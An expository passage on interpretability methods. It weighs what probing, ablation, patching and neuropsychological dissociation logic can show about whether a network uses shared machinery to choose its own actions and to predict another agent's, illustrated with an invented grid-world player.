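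Another of their experiments shows that patching one place at a time can fail. They changed a sentence that said whether one character could see the other's actions. Patching that sentence worked from layer 10 to layer 23, and patching the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. They propose that the model has to match information in the two places, so replacing only one half breaks the match.

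Neither study tests the model's own action, since neither asks the model to choose or pour a drink. The lookback might work for any list of people and objects, including one in which the model is a character. A matched version could name the model as one of the two characters and ask either what the model will do or what the other character will do.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) studies how a model recognises its own output and doesn't test its predictions of others. Researchers inserted words into the model's turn. Asked directly, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that the text was inserted, depending on the subject. The researchers then patched in stored attention information from runs in which the model's intention matched the inserted words, and the probability dropped to 0.16 for one subject and below 0.01 for the other four. The patch worked even at the end of the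 response, just before the model gave its verdict. The researchers infer from this timing that the model compares the text with its intention only when it has to report on it, and that it recognises its own text *implicitly* by a different mechanism, which relies on a representation of how surprising the input is.

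## What a dissociation or an overlap allows one to conclude

Results from probing, ablation and patching don't directly show whether a network predicts others' actions with the machinery that produces its own. The rules for drawing such conclusions come mainly from neuropsychology, where researchers infer how the mind is organised from what people can and can't do after brain damage.

### One ability lost, the other spared

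In a *single dissociation*, damage impairs one ability and spares another. This doesn't show that the damaged part served only the impaired ability, because that ability may have been harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of somebody with a damaged knee who can walk normally but can't run. Both activities use the knee, but running puts more load on it.

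The same thing could happen in a version of the invented grid player in which 100 interchangeable units serve both roles. Suppose its accuracy on its own moves stays at 90% as long as half the units remain, while its forecasting accuracy falls steadily from 80% to the chance level of 25% as units are removed. Removing 40 units leaves accuracy on its own moves at 90% but lowers forecasting accuracy to 58%. The normalised damage is 0 for acting and 0.40 for predicting, so the researcher would seem to have found units used only for prediction, although every unit serves both roles. Normalising doesn't prevent this mistake because it corrects for each ability's starting accuracy but not for how quickly that accuracy declines.

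A single dissociation can still be strong evidence against a theory that rules it out. The philosopher Davies gives an example from memory research in *Double Dissociation*. In the standard model of the 1960s, new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. The patient HM could repeat six digits but could no longer form lasting memories of new events, which fitted the model if only the later stage had failed. But another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits and still learned new material normally, which should have been impossible if the model was right. Chater likewise argues that even one dissociation is a powerful constraint if whole classes of model can't reproduce it.

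The simulation view similarly implies a dependence in one direction. If it is right, a network that loses its move-choosing components shouldn't be able to forecast, but one that loses something needed only for forecasting may still play well. Removing set P from the invented player harmed its forecasts and hardly affected its own moves, which fits both the simulation view and the theory view. Removing set G is more informative because it ruined the player's own moves but left its forecasts almost intact, so the forecasts evidently don't need those units.

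### What a double dissociation rules out

Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test in 1955. In a *double dissociation*, one lesion impairs task A and spares task B, while another does the reverse. A short proof shows that differences in difficulty can't explain this pattern.

Suppose both tasks depend on one resource, and having more of it never makes either task worse. Let f(r) be the accuracy at acting and g(r) the accuracy at predicting when an amount *r* of the resource remains. The first lesion leaves r₁ and the second leaves r₂.

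- If the network acts better after the first lesion, then f(r₁) > f(r₂), so r₁ must be greater than r₂.
- If it predicts better after the second lesion, then g(r₂) > g(r₁), so r₂ must be greater than r₁.

The first lesion would have to leave both more and less of the resource than the second, which is impossible. A single resource of this kind therefore cannot produce the invented player's results. Its own-move accuracy is 83.5% without P and 38% without G, while its forecasting accuracy is 36% without P and 74.5% without G.

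The proof compares two lesions on the same task. Tim Shallice showed in 1988 that comparing two tasks after the same lesion isn't enough. Suppose that light damage leaves a network with 85% accuracy at acting and 60% at predicting, and severe damage leaves it with 30% and 40%. The lightly damaged network is better at acting than at predicting, and the severely damaged one is better at predicting than at acting, which looks like a double dissociation. But the lightly damaged network outperforms the other on both tasks, and a single resource would produce this pattern if acting tolerated small losses of it and collapsed under larger ones. Davies points out that even two patients who each score in the normal range on one task and below it on the other may not meet Shallice's stricter condition, because all their scores could lie close to the cut-off. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, in *Wanted*,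 therefore propose statistical tests for deciding whether a dissociation is present.

### Double dissociations without separate modules

The proof assumes that damage reduces a single quantity, that more of it never hurts performance, and that a given amount of damage always has the same effect. Each of these assumptions can be false in a network that has no separate module for either task, so the proof does not rule out every such network.

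David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) examines a network in which damage can reduce more than one quantity. The network reads words aloud by mapping their spelling to meaning and their meaning to pronunciation. According to Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, it had 32 units for spelling, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for pronunciation, and learned 40 words. Activity passes from the spelling units through a layer of hidden units to the meaning units, producing a rough version of the word's meaning. A loop through a group of "clean-up" units then corrects it. The network uses both pathways for every word.

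Concrete words such as "rope" had more features of meaning than abstract ones such as "role", and the clean-up loop worked better for them. Removing 20% of the connections from the spelling units to the hidden units severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared that of concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words more. Real patients show both patterns, since one read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and another read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. The network has no separate stores for the two kinds of word, although someone who knew only these results might infer that it does.

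But the two lesions did show that the pathways differ in how much each contributes to each kind of word. Bullinaria thinks the only remaining disagreement is whether to call the two places "modules". So in the grid player, P and G needn't be a prediction module and an action module. Each could contribute to both prediction and action, in different proportions.

Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network without hidden units. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage between spelling and meaning usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage, some of the 100 copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units disproportionately harmed only concrete words. Their criterion for a dissociation was loose, since a single network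 met it by making a larger error on either kind of word. If the two errors were equal on average and varied slightly at random, about half of the networks would do worse on abstract words and about half on concrete words.

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) base their argument entirely on chance variation among lesions. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to turn nouns into plurals and verbs into past tenses, including regular forms such as "houses" and irregular ones such as "mice". They then damaged one trained network in 1,065 different ways, each time removing a random 3% of its connections, and scored its performance as a percentage of the intact network's.

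Most lesions caused moderate damage, but the results formed a skewed bell curve. Some lesions left the network good at irregular nouns and poor at regular verbs, and others did the reverse, although the network had only one route for all words and every lesion was equally severe. Juola and Plunkett conclude that double dissociations may just be the two ends of such a distribution. Neurologists are more likely to write up the unusual patients at the ends than the ordinary ones in the middle.

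Part of this spread comes from small numbers. The intact network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so each further mistake lowered its score by five percentage points. Small numbers can't explain the variation for regular verbs, because there were more than 800 of them.

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner objected to the remaining assumption, that more of the resource never makes either task worse, in 1988 and again in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003). If a quantity helps one task and hinders the other, changing it will improve one and impair the other, so that quantity alone can produce a double dissociation. This is quite possible in networks, where removing units sometimes improves performance. In the grid player, a component that pulls every answer toward the nearest apple would improve the player's own moves and worsen its forecasts about the pear collector.

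Kadlec and van Rooij credit Dunn and Kirsner with a stronger pattern, the *reversed association*, that is enough to infer at least two processes. It requires at least three conditions. Performance on the two tasks changes in opposite directions between one pair of conditions and in the same direction between another pair. A single quantity can't produce both patterns if performance on each task either always rises or always falls as that quantity increases.

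The invented player meets this condition. The network without S, the set of early units, has higher own-move accuracy than the network without G (51% versus 38%) but lower forecasting accuracy (47% versus 74.5%). The intact network is more accurate than the network without S on both measures, at 90% and 80%. At least two things must therefore differ between these versions of the network. The argument doesn't show that these things are modules, or where they are.

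### How defenders of the method reply

Davies accepts that a double dissociation doesn't prove separate modules, but denies that neuropsychologists ever needed it to, because no scientific evidence logically entails the theory that explains it. They have to judge whether separate modules explain a particular double dissociation better than the alternatives do, given everything else we know. Models like Plaut's made this comparison harder by adding credible alternatives.

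One can put the comparison in numbers with Bayes' theorem:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result with two routes ÷ probability with one route)

Suppose a researcher initially thinks one route is four times as likely as two. If the double dissociation had a probability of 0.05 with two routes and 0.001 with one, observing it would raise the odds of two routes from 1:4 to 12.5:1.

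A later study by Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow provides an estimate for one route. They lesioned copies of a similar network 13,720 times, removing 1% of the connections each time. By their strictest definition, an intact ability kept at least 95% of its original performance and an impaired one kept no more than half. Regular verbs survived while irregular ones failed in 126 networks, and the reverse happened in one. From this, Davies estimates that the probability of a double dissociation is about 1.3 in a million. The figure matches the chance that two lesions picked at random will be one of each kind:

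2 × (126 ÷ 13,720) × (1 ÷ 13,720) ≈ 0.0000013

So double dissociations occur in a single-route network, but by this definition they are extremely rare. This estimate isn't enough by itself, because the formula also requires the probability of a double dissociation in a two-route network. Davies suggests measuring that probability by training and damaging a two-route network in the same way. The lopsided counts are also useful evidence because, as Plunkett and Bandelow point out, single-route accounts predict that one direction of dissociation will be more common, while accounts with separate modules do not.

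Bullinaria replies that in a small network, a single unit may matter so much to an output that it acts as a module of its own. When Bullinaria trained a network with 30 hidden units on regular and irregular patterns, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the total of all contributions, compared with very few in a network with 100 hidden units. Losing one such contribution could change the answer drastically. According to Bullinaria, apparent double dissociations in small networks turn into single ones as the networks grow, and avoiding them may take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs. But damage spread over an entire network can still produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity each protect an item.

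Even when a network has separate modules, lesions may not reveal them. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal its modules.

Still, a researcher with a network is much better placed than a neurologist. Juola and Plunkett note that one can damage the same network repeatedly, so that the results describe averages instead of odd cases. The invented researcher chose P and G on one set of grids and tested them on another, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Comparing them with several thousand random sets of 40 units would show how unlikely. These steps would not rule out two components that both serve both roles in different proportions, as in Plaut's network. To test for that, the researcher has to check how small the lesser effect is.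 Removing P damages the player's own moves by 0.10, and removing random sets of units damages them by 0.05, so P can contribute very little to acting unless other components compensate for its loss.

### Why an overlap needs controls of its own

An overlap is no easier to interpret than a dissociation. Neuropsychologists distrust joint impairments as evidence of a shared component because separate components may lie next to each other in the brain, where one injury can destroy both. Removing an entire layer from a network can likewise disable separate components together. Removing smaller sets of units reduces this risk, but an overlap could still have several other explanations.

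- Both roles may share perception. The control tasks of naming a square's contents and counting steps test for this.
- Both roles may share an output stage, because both end in the same few moves. The researcher can train a version that gives its own move as a direction and its forecast as the square where the other agent will end up. Overlap that depends only on producing the word "left" should then disappear.
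- A unit may have several unrelated functions. If it carries the same action in both roles, removing it should harm the same moves in both, for example "left" in acting and "left" in forecasting. Otherwise, removing directions instead of units can separate the functions.
- A forecast may prepare a response. If the other agent is about to go left, a player that has to avoid it may already be preparing its own next move. The researcher can use a game in which the right response to "left" is sometimes "up" and sometimes "down". If a probe trained on the player's own moves reads "left" during the forecast, it has found a common code for the action. If it reads "up" or "down", it has found the response.

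The last explanation is a serious alternative in research on mirror neurons, because a monkey that watches somebody reach for food may have good reason to prepare a movement. In the invented grids, preparation is unlikely because the agents are too far apart to affect each other. In most games and conversations they can affect each other, so preparation is harder to rule out.

### Patients, people born without arms, and brain stimulation

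The human evidence illustrates these arguments, although most of it concerns recognising actions rather than predicting them. In *What is the role of motor simulation in action and object recognition?*, Negri, Rumiati and colleagues (2007) tested 37 people who had had a stroke on one side of the brain. Those who were worse at performing actions with objects also tended to be worse at recognising those actions. But some recognised gestures they could no longer produce properly.

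*Shared and Distinct Neuroanatomic Regions Critical for Tool-related Action Production and Recognition* (Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum, 2015) compared how well 131 people could perform and recognize tool-related actions after a stroke in the left hemisphere. Damage to motor and somatosensory cortex and to the inferior parietal lobule mainly impaired performance. Damage farther back, where the temporal and occipital lobes meet, was associated with a rarer pattern in which recognition was more impaired than performance. Damage to the posterior middle temporal gyrus, which is largely outside the areas where researchers expect to find human mirror neurons, impaired both.

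Defenders of motor theories can point to the correlation across patients. They can also argue that somebody who fails to perform a gesture may have lost only a late stage, such as turning a plan into muscle commands, and may still use the intact plan to recognise gestures. Critics answer that neighbouring regions could produce the correlation, and that a patient who can't perform actions but recognises them normally shows that recognition doesn't require production. The critics' argument seems stronger against the claim that recognition needs the *whole* production system than against the claim that the two share an early stage. The invented player would also seem to have a shared early stage to somebody who had removed only set G.

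Lingnau and Downing note that definitions and tests of apraxia, a disorder of skilled action, tend to focus on producing gestures and using tools, not on understanding actions. A diagnosis alone therefore doesn't show whether a patient's recognition of actions is intact.

*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), by Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza, reports a test that doesn't depend on brain damage. The participants were a small group of people born with absent or severely shortened upper limbs. In eight experiments, they perceived, anticipated, remembered and understood arm and hand actions as well as other people did, despite some variation between individuals. Because it tested anticipation, the study bears more directly on prediction than most do. The participants had never performed the movements, so they could hardly have used the motor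 commands for those movements to predict them.

Supporters of simulation can reply that these participants may simulate an action's goal with other parts of the body. Gazzola, van der Worp and colleagues (2007) found that people born without hands activated brain areas for moving their feet when they watched hand actions. If this counts as simulation, the observer must be reusing something more abstract than a particular movement, perhaps a plan for reaching an object. Vannuscorps and Caramazza later found a limit to their earlier result. When degraded displays showed the actions only as a few moving points of light, people born without upper limbs recognised arm actions less accurately than leg actions. The motor system may therefore help when the visual evidence is poor, without being necessary in ordinary conditions.

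Brain stimulation supports such a contributing role. Michael, Sandberg and colleagues (2014) temporarily disrupted parts of the premotor cortex in healthy volunteers. Disrupting the hand area impaired their understanding of mimed hand actions more than their understanding of mimed mouth actions, and disrupting the lip area did the opposite. This double dissociation shows that the effect is specific to the body part and isn't just general distraction, but it is between two kinds of watched action, not between acting and predicting. These findings are hard to reconcile with the results from people born without arms only if one assumes that anything that normally contributes to an ability is necessary for it. People who never had arms may have learned to understand hand actions in another way.

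### Do macaque mirror neurons "remap" what they see?

Even with detailed recordings, scientists disagree about what a partial overlap means. Pomper and colleagues found that few macaque mirror neurons use the same code for performed and watched actions. In their original title, they claimed that the poor match between the codes challenged "mirroring". In the published reviews, all three reviewers liked the experiment, but none thought the results fully supported the conclusions.

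One reviewer, Luca Bonini of the University of Parma, suggested putting in the title that the neurons "remap, rather than reflect" other individuals' actions. On this reading, the neurons may convert a watched action into a different pattern that is useful to the observer, perhaps one related to the observer's own possible actions. A mirror mechanism then doesn't need a matched code. Bonini also wanted the study to abandon the concept of understanding. Another reviewer objected that the data didn't really favour either side.

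In reply, Pomper and colleagues separated the hypothesis that watching an action evokes the same representation as performing it from the hypothesis that this representation contributes to understanding. They argued that the second hypothesis depends on the first, so evidence against the first undermines the second, but evidence for the first wouldn't establish the second. They agreed that someone would have to manipulate the neurons to find out whether they contribute to perception. They also conceded that the matching periods, though few, are too common to be chance, so any theory of these neurons has to explain them.

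Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Most of these neurons don't count as shared if sharing requires the same code for one's own actions and others'. If it only requires that one code can be converted into the other, low cross-decoding isn't evidence against sharing, but the criterion is much easier to meet, as the attempts to align only four actions showed. To test for "remapping" in a network, a researcher would have to determine the transformation from some actions and then use it to patch activations for others. Success would be evidence of a systematic relation between the codes, though not of shared components.

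### From patterns of results to conclusions

The table gives the strongest conclusion each pattern supports, assuming matched grids and adequate random controls. "Transfer" means successful cross-decoding, and the cross-role patches copy a forecast into an acting run.

| Probes | Removing components | Patching | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Harms the same moves in both roles, spares the control tasks | Cross-role patches work, and dictated moves work much less well | The roles share components that choose a move, and a code for it |
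| Transfer | Harms both roles and the control tasks | Cross-role patches work | The roles use a common format, but shared perception may explain the damage |
| Transfer | Harms only one role | Cross-role patches fail | The codes look alike, but there is no evidence of common use |
| No transfer | Units harm both roles, directions harm only one | Only within-role patches work | The roles share units but use separate subspaces |
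| No transfer | One set harms acting, another harms forecasting | Only within-role patches work | The roles have largely separate action codes at this layer |
| Not tested | Harms only forecasts | Not tested | Forecasting needs something that acting doesn't, and may still reuse the rest |
| Not tested | Harms only own moves | Not tested | Forecasting doesn't need these components |
| Any result | Any result | Within-role patches fail too | Patching provides no evidence about sharing |

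At layer 6 of the invented player, the transfer ratio and the patching ratio are both 0.80. Removing set S from the layers around layer 6 damages both roles by 0.60 and the naming of squares by only 0.03. This almost matches the first row, but three results are missing. Suppose the researcher now finds that removing small groups of units from S harms the same moves in both roles, that the ability to count steps hardly suffers, and that copying a dictated "left" at layer 6 makes the player go left in only 15% of cases, compared with 69% for a forecast of "left".

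The player then seems to use the same process at this depth to choose its own move and to forecast another's, so acting and forecasting share more than perception or an answer that is ready for output. If step counting had worsened as much as acting and forecasting, the researcher could claim only that all three tasks share a path-finder.

At layer 12, both ratios are 0.10, within-role patches work in 85% of cases, and P and G produce a double dissociation. This matches the row for largely separate action codes. The most natural account of the whole network is that one computation chooses a move for either agent, and later layers then store the result as an action or a forecast. So we can't conclude from the late separation that the player has two independent systems, or from the early overlap that it confuses the other agent's moves with its own. Testing only one of these depths would have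 given a misleading answer.

Two separate move-choosing procedures could still pass all these tests if they used the same units and the same code. Running the forecasts on the acting circuit would help detect them, because a separate forecasting procedure should need many connections that the acting circuit lacks.

### What would count as simulation

The simulation view predicts that the choice of a move is shared, but this sharing isn't enough to establish the view. A defender of theory-theory could say that the player has learned a general rule, "agents take the shortest path to their target", and applies it to both the pear collector and itself. The same components would then be active in both roles. The shared part could also be a tool that is compatible with either view. For example, someone who uses the same calculator for her own taxes and to estimate a neighbour's isn't simulating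 the neighbour.

Goldman requires resemblance and Hurley requires reuse, and these requirements suggest what else to look for. In the player, resemblance means that the mechanism that chooses moves receives the other agent's position and goal in the same form as the player's own.

To test resemblance, the researcher can copy the representation of the target between forecasts and acting runs. If the representation of "pear" from a forecast replaces that of "apple" in an acting run, the player should head for the nearest pear from its own square. Copying "apple" from an acting run into a forecast should produce the move that the player would make from the other agent's square.

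Reuse is harder to test because correct decisions look the same whichever agent makes them. The researcher can therefore teach the player a bad habit. For example, further training on only the player's own moves could make it avoid walls, even when this takes longer. The pear collector still takes the shortest path, and the player receives no new information about the collector. The researcher then has the player predict the collector's moves on grids where the collector's shortest path runs along a wall.

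Suppose that before the training, the player forecasts a wall-avoiding move in 5% of these grids. If the rate stays at 5% afterward, the forecasts come from something that the player's own habits don't affect, as the theory view would predict. If it rises to 60%, the player is attributing its new habit to an agent that doesn't have it. The predicted detours must be around walls near the *other agent*, because detours around walls near the player would show only that the player was repeating its own move.

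Retraining could also spread the habit by accident, since both roles use the same weights. To check this, the researcher can run the retrained network in each role and reset the layer 6 subspace that carries the choice of move to its value in the original network. If this removes the habit from both the forecasts and the player's own moves, both depend on the choice made there. Training the network equally hard on an unrelated task should leave the forecasts unchanged.

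A theory-theorist could still argue that the training changed the player's general theory of agents to include avoiding walls. If so, the player would be using that theory to choose its own moves, and forecasting would reuse its decision-making mechanism. The two views would then no longer predict different results for this network.
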